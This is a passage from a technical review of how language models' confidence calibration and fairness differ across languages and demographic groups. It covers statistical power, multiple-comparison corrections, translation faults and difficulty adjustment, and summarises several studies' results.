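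The researchers kept sentences on which at least 75% of the annotators agreed, then added a copy of each with the other pronoun. This produced 31,756 sentences, about ten times as many as in WinoBias. The pronoun can refer to only one person in 17,624 of them and to either person in the other 14,132.

#### Results for ten models

On the SynthBias sentences with one correct answer, the least accurate of the ten models got the best fairness score:

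| Model | Accuracy | UCerF |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.645 | 0.815 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.840 | 0.793 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.864 | 0.784 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.799 | 0.678 |

Wang and colleagues' main example of what UCerF adds is Mistral-7B on WinoBias. The model ranked fifth of ten on equalized odds but ninth on UCerF, because it was very certain of its wrong answers. The same comparison on SynthBias is less reliable because the published equalized-odds figures for the two Llama-3 models, 0.864 and 0.803, are identical to their accuracies, which looks like a copying error.

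A model can have a high UCerF without being accurate. When Wang and colleagues turned WinoBias into a three-option multiple-choice test, Pythia-1B was right 33.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. It could hardly do the task, so it treated both pronouns alike and had a UCerF of 0.999.

Wang and colleagues accept this result because they regard fairness and performance as separate properties. They suggest multiplying UCerF by accuracy when a single score is needed. On SynthBias, this gives Pythia-1B 0.526 and Falcon-40B 0.666, the highest of the eight models compared. The comparison did not include Llama-3-70B, which would score 0.677 by the same calculation. Multiplying makes the ranking more sensible, but the combined score doesn't show whether a model lacks fairness or performance.

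UCerF also doesn't measure calibration, because it never compares certainty with the share of answers that are correct. Two wrong answers given with complete certainty score a perfect 1, although they are as badly calibrated as possible. A model can also be calibrated for both groups and score below 1. Suppose its confidence is 0.8 in every answer and it is right on 80% of the sentences with each pronoun, with independent errors. It then gets only one sentence right in 32% of pairs, so its UCerF is about 0.89. Within-group calibration can't detect these differences within pairs when they balance out across the groups, so the two measures are useful together.

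The measure is weakest on the ambiguous sentences. These have no correct answer, so Wang and colleagues set desirability equal to certainty whichever person the model chooses. Suppose a pronoun could refer to either a physician or a nurse. A model that picks the physician for "he" and the nurse for "she", with certainty 0.9 both times, gets a UCerF of 1. Its choice depends entirely on the gender stereotype, but the formula compares only the two certainties. To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare the probability the model gives to the same person in both versions of the sentence.

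## Deciding whether a gap between groups is real

Suppose a model is overconfident by 3 percentage points in English and by 8 in Swahili. The 5-point difference might mean that its confidence is less reliable for Swahili speakers. It might also come from chance, unequal group sizes, comparing many groups, faulty translations or harder questions. An evaluator can check for each of these.

### Chance and the number of answers

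Small groups can produce large gaps by chance. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, found that the system wrongly flagged safe items 8 percentage points more often when their language was unclear than when they were in English. The rates were 16.7% (2 of 12 items) and 8.7% (4 of 46). One fewer error among the 12 would have lowered the first rate to 8.3%, just below the English rate. In a simulation, the chance of detecting such a difference with so few items was about 11%.

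An evaluator can work out beforehand how many answers a comparison needs. The signed gap is the average of confidence minus outcome. If accuracy is near 0.8, the outcomes have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the spread of the confidences usually changes this little. With n independent answers in each group, the difference between the two signed gaps has a standard error of

√(0.16/n + 0.16/n) = √(0.32/n).

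A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. For a true difference of 5 points, this gives

n = 2.8² × 0.32/0.05² ≈ 1,000 answers per group.

| Answers per group | 95% interval for the difference | Chance of detecting a 5-point difference |
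|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±11 points | 14% |
| 200 | ±8 points | 24% |
| 500 | ±5 points | 51% |
| 1,000 | ±3.5 points | 80% |
| 2,000 | ±2.5 points | 98% |

With 200 answers per group, a difference must be almost 8 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 5 points, any significant result from a study of that size will therefore exaggerate it.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that the groups are equal. If the observed difference is 5 points with 200 answers per group, the confidence interval runs from −3 to 13 points, so the true difference could be zero or serious. To claim that two groups are about equally well calibrated, an evaluator should decide beforehand the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit in both directions.

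### Asking about both groups with the same questions

If each question comes in two versions, such as one about a male patient and one about a female patient, the evaluator can subtract one result from the other question by question. A question that is hard in both versions lowers accuracy in both, so its difficulty cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two models, and the same formula works for two groups. If r is the correlation between the results for the two versions, the variance per question is

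0.16 + 0.16 − 2r × 0.16 = 0.32 × (1 − r).

With r = 0.5, about 500 questions are enough to detect a 5-point difference, and with r = 0.9, about 100. The reduction is largest when the versions differ by a single sentence, as in Testoni and Calixto's medical questions. Translations may be less closely matched, because a question that is easy in English can be hard in Swahili.

Repeated questions have the opposite effect on an average over all versions: they increase its standard error. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages, Miller found that the standard error of a model's average score was 1.62 points after allowing for the repeated questions. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent would have given 0.86. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding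 that typical evaluations of language models understate standard errors by 40 to 60%.

When no more questions are available, asking each one several times helps up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repeats would help less, because they can't make up for having only 198 questions.

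### Unequal group sizes

Because ECE is biased upward in small samples, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.02 on 2,000 English answers and 0.07 on 200 Swahili ones, using ten bins. An evaluator who compared the two would report a 5-point gap where none exists. The signed gap doesn't have this bias, but it is noisier in small groups.

Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues found this problem in a network that detects malignant skin lesions (*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, 2023). Their data had about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. Over 25 random splits of the data, ECE and several other measures tended to be better for light-skinned patients. When they cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one, the differences disappeared.

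Shrinking the larger group also makes it harder to detect a real difference, so Ricci Lara and colleagues repeated the test on simulated data with known probabilities. ECE again rose as the sample shrank, mainly for well-calibrated models, which confirmed that the measure was biased.

An evaluator can check for this by drawing many random sets of 200 answers from the 2,000 English ones and computing the ECE of each. If the Swahili ECE is well within the range of these values, group size could explain the gap.

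Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, recommend a debiased measure of calibration with a confidence interval for every group. They applied this to predictions of reoffending for 4,652 young people in Catalonia. Even after they left out groups with fewer than 100 people in the test set, the intervals were too wide to tell whether the predictions were fair. In a study of depression with data on more than 400,000 people, they could show that calibration was better for some groups than for others.

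It is better to report both an interval for each group and an interval for the difference between groups. Separate intervals let experts judge each group's figures for themselves, but they are easy to misread. With 1,000 answers per group, each signed gap has an interval of ±2.5 points. If the gaps differ by 4 points, these intervals overlap, yet the difference is significant because its own interval is ±3.5 points. Separate intervals also ignore any precision gained by asking both groups the same questions.

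### Searching through many groups

If a model is equally calibrated in 16 languages and an evaluator runs an independent test for each, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The number of tests grows quickly when a study also varies the model, the measure and the settings. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a study of language models in hiring, combined six models, five measures, four demographic comparisons and eight combinations of settings, which makes 960 tests. If there were no real differences, about 48 of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

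The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real differences. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to flag groups for which a model performs differently. The procedure starts from each group's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most its rank times 0.05/m, and flags that group and every group before it.

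Suppose the p-values for ten languages are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.040 and five values above 0.05. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The procedure flags the first four languages. Bonferroni would flag only the first, and an evaluator who made no correction would flag the first five.

Chance also widens the difference between the best and worst groups. With 200 answers in each of 16 languages and equal calibration in all of them, the highest and lowest signed gaps would still differ by about 10 points on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this difference and several other summaries overstate how much performance varies across groups. They propose computing the variance of the group figures and subtracting the average squared standard error. If the 16 signed gaps have a standard deviation of 4 points,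 their variance is 0.0016. With a variance of 0.16 per answer, the average squared standard error is 0.16/200 = 0.0008. Subtracting it leaves 0.0008, so the true standard deviation is probably nearer 2.8 points.

The bootstrap adds more chance variation, as it does with ECE, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second correction when computing intervals. They simulated 100 groups with equal accuracy. The ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while the corrected ones contained it more than 99% of the time. On real income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a classifier's true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

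These corrections account only for the tests an evaluator counts. An evaluator who tries several groupings and reports the most striking one has made more comparisons than the report shows, so it helps to write down the groups and measures before looking at the results. An evaluator who can't limit the groups in advance can use bounds that hold for all of them at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) gives an example with 1,275 overlapping subgroups.

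### Faulty translations and labels

If a translation changes the meaning of a question but the answer key stays the same, correct answers may be marked wrong, which can make a model look overconfident in that language.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in MGSM, although professional translators had prepared the test. GPT-5 answered 97.6% of the English problems correctly and 80.0% of the French ones. One cause was that the program that read the answers did not recognise French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand. Accepting these formats raised the French score by about 10 points. Some translations were also wrong. One German translation left out the word "not" in a question about how many girls were not in the girl scouts. With both problems fixed, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French, a difference of three questions.

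They looked for questions that most strong models failed in one language, retranslated them, and checked whether the models could then answer. If not, they retranslated again or reworded the original. This method finds many faults with little effort, but only those that lower scores, and repeating it until the models succeed could remove some real difficulty along with the errors. The remaining 1.2 points may therefore understate the true gap.

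Smaller effects appear across many languages. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied machine translations of five benchmarks into languages of the European Union. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points, after controlling for whether the model had answered the English version correctly and for faults in the English text. The errors hardly changed how models ranked, but they can still distort a comparison between languages, which depends on the scores themselves.

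A statistical test can pick out suspect questions when many models have answered them. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used answers from about 100 models to estimate each question's difficulty in each language. To put English and the other language on the same scale, they used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty rank as anchors. They then used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to test whether each remaining question had become harder or easier relative to the anchors.

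This test can show which questions to send to a translator, but not whether the translation is at fault. It also can't show that all the questions are harder in Swahili, because the anchor questions would be harder too.

### Harder questions: Grimbly's study of 16 African languages

Even a perfectly translated question can be harder for a model that has seen little text in the language, and difficulty alone tends to raise overconfidence and ECE. Swahili speakers still get unreliable confidence figures when difficulty causes the gap, but the cause affects the remedy. If the model doesn't understand the questions, improving its Swahili matters more than improving how it reports confidence.

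In a November 2026 study, Grimbly tried to separate weaker confidence from harder questions. The study measured how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones in English and in 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and isiZulu. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option questions per language, which professional translators adapted from MMLU. A second, AfriXNLI, has 600 sentence pairs per language, and the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Grimbly also ran three other benchmarks as checks and asked each question several times with the options in different positions.

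The analysis covers ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families. Grimbly left out three models adapted for African languages because they did no better than guessing, even in English. Grimbly measured token probability, verbalised confidence (with a separate prompt) and self-consistency over ten samples. Most results come from the seven models with both token-probability and verbalised figures.

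On AfriMMLU, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Accuracy was 69% and 35%, respectively. On AfriXNLI, the AUROCs were 0.78 in English and 0.58 in the African languages.

Lower accuracy in African languages does not by itself produce the AUROC gap with English. Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages, and the gap hardly changed. This was expected, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of correct answers.

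#### Two ways to adjust for difficulty

Choosing which English questions to keep makes a large difference. Grimbly scored the difficulty of each English question by how many of 5,226 other models had got it wrong, then compared the languages in several ways:

| English questions used | African minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.216 | −0.233 to −0.198 |
| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | +0.015 | −0.039 to +0.056 |
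| All, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 | −0.048 to +0.057 |
| All, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.209 to −0.172 |

The second row compares only the hardest English questions with all of the African-language questions. The gap nearly vanishes because confidence also ranks answers poorly on hard English questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. The African-language ECE was 0.19 higher than the English ECE when all English questions were included, but 0.09 lower when only the hardest were, because the models gave confident wrong answers to many of the hardest English questions.

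For the last row, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by English difficulty, computed both AUROCs within each group and averaged each one across the groups. Most of the gap remained. With other ways of weighting the groups and a second difficulty score, 54% to 91% of it remained.

Matching accuracy tests whether the model's confidence is worse in the African languages than in English when the model does equally badly in both. Matching English difficulty tests whether it is worse on questions that are about equally hard in English. This comparison removes the advantage that confidence in English gets from telling easy questions from hard ones, but it keeps the questions that are easy in English and hard in the African languages.

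Neither result shows why confidence is worse in the African languages. "Equal difficulty" means equally difficult in English, and accuracy in the African languages was still 46 to 56 points lower on the easiest 40% of questions. Across the ten difficulty groups, the AUROC gap closely followed the accuracy gap. The models' confidence signals might be weaker in these languages, or poor language comprehension might make most of their answers near-guesses, which are hard to rank in any language.

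Matching accuracy doesn't show which of these explanations is right either. Confidence may rank answers poorly in both languages for different reasons. On the hardest English questions, for example, the cause may be common misconceptions. A better test would use questions that a model answers equally well in both languages, at an accuracy well above guessing. AfriMMLU has few such questions for the models tested. In the difficulty groups where the two accuracies were within ten points, English accuracy was between 16% and 40%, and guessing would give 25%.

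Grimbly machine-translated the questions in African languages into English before giving them to the models. Accuracy rose by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06, and the gap at equal English difficulty shrank by about a quarter. Reading the question in an African language therefore seems to cause part of the gap. The rest could come from errors in either translation as well as from the models.

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao (2026) found a gap between languages that remained after matching on accuracy. Three commercial services classified the same 1,000 items in 51 languages, and English answers passed a confidence threshold of 0.9 more often even after Yao reweighted every language to the same accuracy. This is consistent with Grimbly's result, because passing a fixed threshold depends on how high the confidence is, as well as how well it ranks answers.

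#### Verbalised confidence

Stated percentages were less reliable than token probabilities in the African languages. On AfriMMLU, stated percentages had an ECE of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, both had an ECE of 0.231. Stated percentages also ranked answers less well in the African languages (AUROC 0.54) than in English (0.71).

The answers under the two prompts matched on only 73% of the African-language questions, so different answers could explain part of the extra calibration error. But where the answers matched, the difference in calibration error was still 0.105. On AfriXNLI the overall difference was only 0.009, so the result may not hold for other tasks. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 9% of verbalised replies in African languages that lacked a readable answer or confidence. Self-consistency gave much the same pattern as token probability.

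#### How many questions a model could answer

Coverage at the English error rate, described earlier, averaged 7.6% for the African languages on AfriMMLU, with an interval from 5.1% to 10.4%. A person would have to handle the other 92% of questions. Swahili had the highest coverage, at about 20%.

Low accuracy explains about half of the shortfall. A perfect ranking would put all the right answers first and then add wrong ones until the error rate reached the English level. With 35% accuracy in the African languages and 69% in English, coverage would then be about 0.35/0.69, or 51%. Poor ranking accounts for the drop from 51% to 7.6%.

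Grimbly corrected each model's confidence in each language with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to observed accuracy. On questions not used for the fitting, this cut ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. Coverage did not change, because the curve always rises and so keeps the answers in the same order. A report that gave only the corrected ECE would make these models look ready to use.

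The 7.6% applies to fairly small open models on translated multiple-choice questions. Grimbly did not test stronger models, and the figure may be very different for them, since GPT-5 was right on 98.4% of the corrected Swahili problems in MGSM.

### What to report

To judge a claimed gap between groups, a reader needs each group's number of separate questions, accuracy, mean confidence, signed gap between confidence and accuracy, ECE and AUROC, with intervals that keep repeated versions of a question together. It also helps to report the ECE that a calibrated model would get by chance in a group of that size. The reader also needs an interval for the difference between groups, the number of comparisons made, and any correction for them.

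For translated questions, the report should describe the checks on the translations, the answer key and the program that reads the answers, and show whether the gap changes when suspect questions are left out. Grimbly recommends giving both the raw gap and one adjusted for difficulty, and naming the English questions and difficulty score used for the adjustment. If people will use a confidence threshold, Yao recommends reporting the share of requests that pass it in each language. The report should also give the error rate among those requests, because a model can pass many requests in one language and get more of them wrong than in another.

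## What studies have found about confidence across groups

The largest well-documented differences in calibration are between languages. Differences by a patient's sexual orientation, religion, race, sex or age are smaller or have weaker evidence behind them, and some nearly disappear when studies use a suitable control.

### One added sentence about a patient

Testoni and Calixto made the cleanest comparison, using versions of 2,364 medical questions that differed by only one sentence. The four-option questions came from the US medical licensing exam, and none originally mentioned sexual orientation, religion or psychiatry. Near the end of each case description, Testoni and Calixto added "The patient identifies as heterosexual" or "The patient identifies as homosexual". Other versions described the patient as Catholic, Muslim or atheist, or combined a religion with an orientation.

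Nine models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5.1, answered each version ten times with the options reshuffled. Confidence was one minus the normalised entropy of the ten answers.

Any irrelevant sentence might distract a model, so the "heterosexual" version is the right control for the "homosexual" one. In this table, each cell gives the change from the original question, first for the "heterosexual" sentence and then for the "homosexual" one:

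| Model | Accuracy (points) | Confidence (points) | Brier score (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.74 / −2.92 | −0.95 / −2.56 | +13.6 / +29.3 | +1.13 / +1.85 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −2.65 / −7.21 | −1.99 / −5.49 | +13.5 / +32.0 | +0.26 / +1.87 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 / −3.05 | +0.14 / −0.13 | +9.0 / +10.8 | +0.96 / +1.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.80 / −1.35 | −0.81 / −1.27 | −1.6 / +6.0 | −0.28 / +0.01 |

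All nine models lost more accuracy with the "homosexual" sentence than with the "heterosexual" one. The difference between the two sentences was statistically significant in accuracy for two models and in Brier score for six.

#### Whether calibration suffered

Testoni and Calixto describe the effect as a "calibration crisis", mainly because of the Brier scores. The percentage increases in those scores look large partly because the starting scores were low. Llama-3.1-70B started at about 0.08, so its score rose by about 0.023 with the "homosexual" sentence and about 0.011 with the "heterosexual" one, a difference of about 0.013.

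Lower accuracy with the "homosexual" sentence explains more than half of that difference. The outcome variance is 0.144 for the "heterosexual" version, at 82.57% accuracy, and 0.151 for the "homosexual" version, at 81.39%, a difference of about 0.008. Weaker ranking probably explains much of the rest, since the model's AUROC fell by 2.20 points with the "homosexual" sentence and by 0.37 with the "heterosexual" one. This split is approximate because the published accuracies are for one random answer per question, while the Brier scores are for the most common of the ten answers. In their appendix, Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that the Brier score is not a pure measure of calibration, and they also report expected calibration error (ECE).

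The ECE figures show a much smaller effect. Averaging the published changes over the nine models gives:

| Inserted description | Accuracy (points) | Confidence (points) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | −1.2 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Homosexual | −2.7 | −2.2 | +1.6 |
| Catholic | −0.8 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Muslim | −1.3 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Atheist | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Homosexual and Catholic | −3.0 | −2.2 | +1.5 |
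| Homosexual and Muslim | −2.4 | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| Homosexual and atheist | −2.8 | −1.8 | +1.3 |

ECE was about 1.1 points higher with the "homosexual" sentence than with the "heterosexual" one. The difference was in the same direction for all nine models, so it is unlikely to be chance alone, though the models answered the same questions and are therefore not independent tests. Testoni and Calixto tested changes in ECE only against the original questions, not between the two sentences. Confidence also fell by nearly as much as accuracy, which limited the harm to calibration. GPT-4.1-mini was an exception, as its accuracy fell by 3 points while its confidence hardly changed.

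The religious descriptions had about the same effect as the "heterosexual" sentence, or a smaller one. On average, adding a religion to the "homosexual" sentence changed accuracy little and did not raise ECE. Testoni and Calixto report that combined identities often did more harm than either alone, which was true of some models. For example, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 5.58 points of accuracy when the patient was described as homosexual and Catholic, against 2.37 and 1.10 for the separate descriptions.

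Even the ECE figures are hard to interpret, because entropy-based confidence is not a probability of being correct. If one of ten identical answers changes, self-consistency falls from 1 to 0.9, but the entropy-based figure falls from 1 to 0.77. A sentence that changes only a few of a model's answers can therefore change this confidence a lot. As a check, Testoni and Calixto repeated part of the analysis with token probabilities, and Llama-3.1-70B's Brier score again rose about twice as much with the "homosexual" sentence (23.5% against 12.1%). They did not report ECE for that check. Self-consistency, computed from the same ten answers, would have given a clearer test.

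#### Other wordings and question types

The size of the effect depends on how the prompt mentions the patient's sexual orientation. When Testoni and Calixto put it in the opening phrase, as in "a 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual", OpenBioLLM-70B lost 3.50 points of accuracy instead of 7.21. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" gave results similar to those from the original sentence.

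On a separate set of 423 questions about psychiatry and substance use, the four models tested showed almost no difference between the two orientations. This is surprising because one might expect stereotypes about mental illness to matter most there, but the set is too small to rule out a difference of a few points.

Three models also answered open-ended versions of the main questions. GPT-5-mini rewrote the questions, grouped the answers and marked them, and an intensive care doctor agreed with 89% of its marks. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.81 points with the "homosexual" sentence and 0.64 with the "heterosexual" one, while its confidence fell by 2.29 and 1.81 points. Its overconfidence therefore rose by about 1.5 points for patients described as homosexual and fell by about 1.2 for those described as heterosexual. In one case, GPT-5.1 changed its explanation of kidney failure from the correct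 one, caused by cirrhosis, to an HIV-related disease that nothing in the description supported, and it remained highly confident.

The evidence for lower accuracy is stronger than the evidence for worse calibration. Both matter in a clinic because patients whose records mention that they are gay may get wrong answers slightly more often, and a confidence threshold may not catch all the extra errors.

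### Languages

Differences between languages are several times larger. *Beyond the Final Layer* compared eight families of open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of human-translated multiple-choice questions. MMMLU covers 15 languages and Belebele, a reading test, covers 122 languages and dialects. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option. On MMMLU, the averages were:

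| Model | ECE, English (%) | ECE, other languages (%) | AUROC, English (%) | AUROC, other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2 | 57.1 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 73.8 | 63.7 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71.1 | 57.4 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

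The study's best-known figures, 4.6% and 23.1%, come from Llama 3, which had the widest calibration gap between English and other languages of the eight models tested. They cover 14 languages besides English, rather than over 100. Half the models had gaps of less than about 6.5 points, and Olmo3 was slightly worse calibrated in English. English had a more consistent advantage in how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, with AUROC 6 to 16 points higher for every model.

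Training on more languages may reduce the ECE gap between languages. The gap was 1.6 points for Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, and 5.5 points for Qwen2.5, which was trained on 29. The two models also differ in other ways, including the amount of training text. On Belebele, Llama 3's Brier score tended to be worse for languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.59), but this may largely reflect lower accuracy in those languages.

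Llama 3 must also have been overconfident in many of its answers on MMMLU, although the study describes it as underconfident outside English. Its average confidence was 36.0% and its accuracy was about 43%. If it had been underconfident at every confidence level in every language, its average ECE would have equaled the gap between those figures, about 7%, but it was above 22%. The Chinese result looks especially odd, because Llama 3 was right on 23.1% of the questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Aya was right on 52.2%. This may be due to a fault in the prompt or in how the researchers read the answers, although leaving out Chinese would lower Llama 3's average ECE by only about a point.

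A model can have a low ECE even when most of its answers are wrong. In Yoruba, Llama 3's ECE was only 8.2%, its lowest outside English, but it was right 27.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

None of these comparisons adjusts for difficulty, although Llama 3 was right on 61.2% of the English questions and 41.5% of the non-English ones. Grimbly found that matching African languages to English on accuracy almost removed the gap in ranking, while matching on English difficulty left most of it.

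The gap between English and other languages also appeared when Llama 3 wrote its own answers. Averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, ECE was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in other languages on open factual questions, and 14.7% and 30.1% on school mathematics. But with P(True), the mathematics figures were 11.0% and 12.6%, so the gap can almost disappear when confidence is measured differently.

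#### Reading confidence from an earlier layer

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its probabilities are normally calculated from the output of the last one. *Beyond the Final Layer* applied the same calculation to the output of each earlier layer and recorded the probability it gave to the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved steadily up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers before the end (from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3) and then got worse.

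The researchers suggest that the late-middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and that the last layers turn it into output shaped mostly by English training. The pattern fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by changing the training.

A correction called LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble) builds on this finding. For each language, it uses marked questions to find the layers with a lower ECE than the last layer, then averages those layers' probabilities. On separate test questions, this lowered Llama 3's average ECE on MMMLU from 22.4% to 6.0%. Adding a correction fitted separately for each language lowered it to 3.1%.

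Some of that improvement may come from treating languages separately rather than from using earlier layers. The comparison method corrected the last layer's confidence with a single correction for all languages, and it lowered ECE only to 20.2%. Grimbly's separate corrections for each language lowered ECE to about 0.05 using ordinary token probabilities. There is better evidence that earlier layers help in AUROC, which a correction cannot raise if it keeps answers in the same order of confidence. LACE raised Llama 3's AUROC from 64.1% to 72.9%, though Aya's hardly changed.

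LACE worked less well when the model wrote its own answers. On held-out mathematics questions, it cut ECE outside English from 38.4% to 19.3% but raised it in English from 14.8% to 18.1%. On open factual questions, it lowered ECE outside English only from 25.7% to 21.1%.

#### What instruction tuning does in other languages

Tuning a model on examples in widely used languages can raise its confidence in languages that the examples do not include. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three small open-weight models and tested them on two translated multiple-choice tests in 29 and 42 languages. After tuning on OpenHermes, a set of example requests and responses, the models had these averages on the 42-language test:

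| Model | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | ECE after tuning with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.326, 0.372 | 0.051, 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.354, 0.372 | 0.041, 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.431, 0.439 | 0.023, 0.071 | 0.032 |

The tuning examples included no Yoruba. After tuning, confidence rose in Yoruba but accuracy stayed the same, so the models became overconfident. Label smoothing reduced this overconfidence without needing any Yoruba examples. Ordinary training pushes the target's probability towards 1, while label smoothing in this study gave the target 90% of the weight and spread the remaining 10% evenly over all the options.

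Tuning did not have this effect on every model. On the 29-language test, Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.132 after tuning, and Gemma2-2B's accuracy rose from 13.7% to 25.3%. The summary that tuning brings little or no accuracy gain therefore holds for only some models and tests.

Measured calibration also depends on how the evaluator obtains the confidence figure. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared methods in seven languages and found that English was the best calibrated under every method. Tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities and of agreement among samples, but it improved the calibration of confidence that models stated in words or numbers. Token probabilities were still the best calibrated of the methods, and stated numbers were the worst. Terranova and colleagues also argue that speakers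 of different languages understand phrases such as "probably" differently, so a translated hedge may not convey the same confidence.

These findings agree with earlier work on older models. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Ahuja and colleagues that found worse calibration in languages with little training text and in languages unlike English.

### Predictions about people

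Sometimes a model gives a risk score, the probability that something is true of a person, rather than its confidence in an answer. Calibration then means that it is true of about 30% of the people given a score of 0.3. An error in the score directly affects the person described.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on US census data. Each prompt listed ten facts about a working person, including age, occupation, education, sex and race, and the model had to answer whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The test set had 160,000 people, so chance explains little of the overall results. When the models chose between two lettered answers, their expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for a simple statistical model trained on census records.

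The researchers compared Black, White and Asian people, the three largest racial groups in the data. The tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B had the widest gaps. Among people with the same actual chance of a high income, they scored Black people an average of 0.17 and 0.13 lower than Asian people, respectively. A lender using a fixed score threshold would therefore have required Black applicants to have a higher actual chance of a high income than Asian applicants. Most of the other tuned models had smaller gaps in the same direction, while the untuned versions tended to overestimate Black people's incomes relative to the other groups.

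Cruz and colleagues suggest that this reversal comes from how widely the scores spread. Untuned models gave nearly everyone a score close to 0.5, and tuned models gave many scores close to 0 or 1. Suppose 30% of one group and 60% of another have high incomes. A model that moves both averages halfway to 0.5 gives them 0.40 and 0.55, overestimating the poorer group by 0.10 and underestimating the richer one by 0.05. A model that doubles their distance from 0.5 gives 0.10 and 0.70, underestimating the poorer group by 0.20 and overestimating the richer one by 0.10. These gaps can arise even if a model doesn't use race. In the models studied, race was the least important of the ten facts, as measured by how much ranking worsened when the researchers shuffled each fact among people.

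Asking for a number instead of a letter improved the calibration of most tuned models. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05, and its differences between racial groups shrank. The study is two years old and its group results cover one outcome in one country, so its figures are weak evidence about current models. However, the effect of spread could occur in any model.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used GPT-4o to infer voters' race from their names. GPT-4o's token probabilities were overconfident in Florida, with an ECE of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for a standard method based on surnames and neighbourhoods. Those ECEs are calculated across all voters in the state, so errors for different racial groups could cancel out.

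#### Emergency patients by age, sex and ethnicity

Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, built a model called PRISM on MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters. It combines laboratory results, heart tracings and data from similar patients to predict 1,443 outcomes for people arriving at an emergency department, including death, intensive care and particular diagnoses. They reported results for 6,356 patients by group:

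| Group | Patients | AUROC, with 95% interval | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
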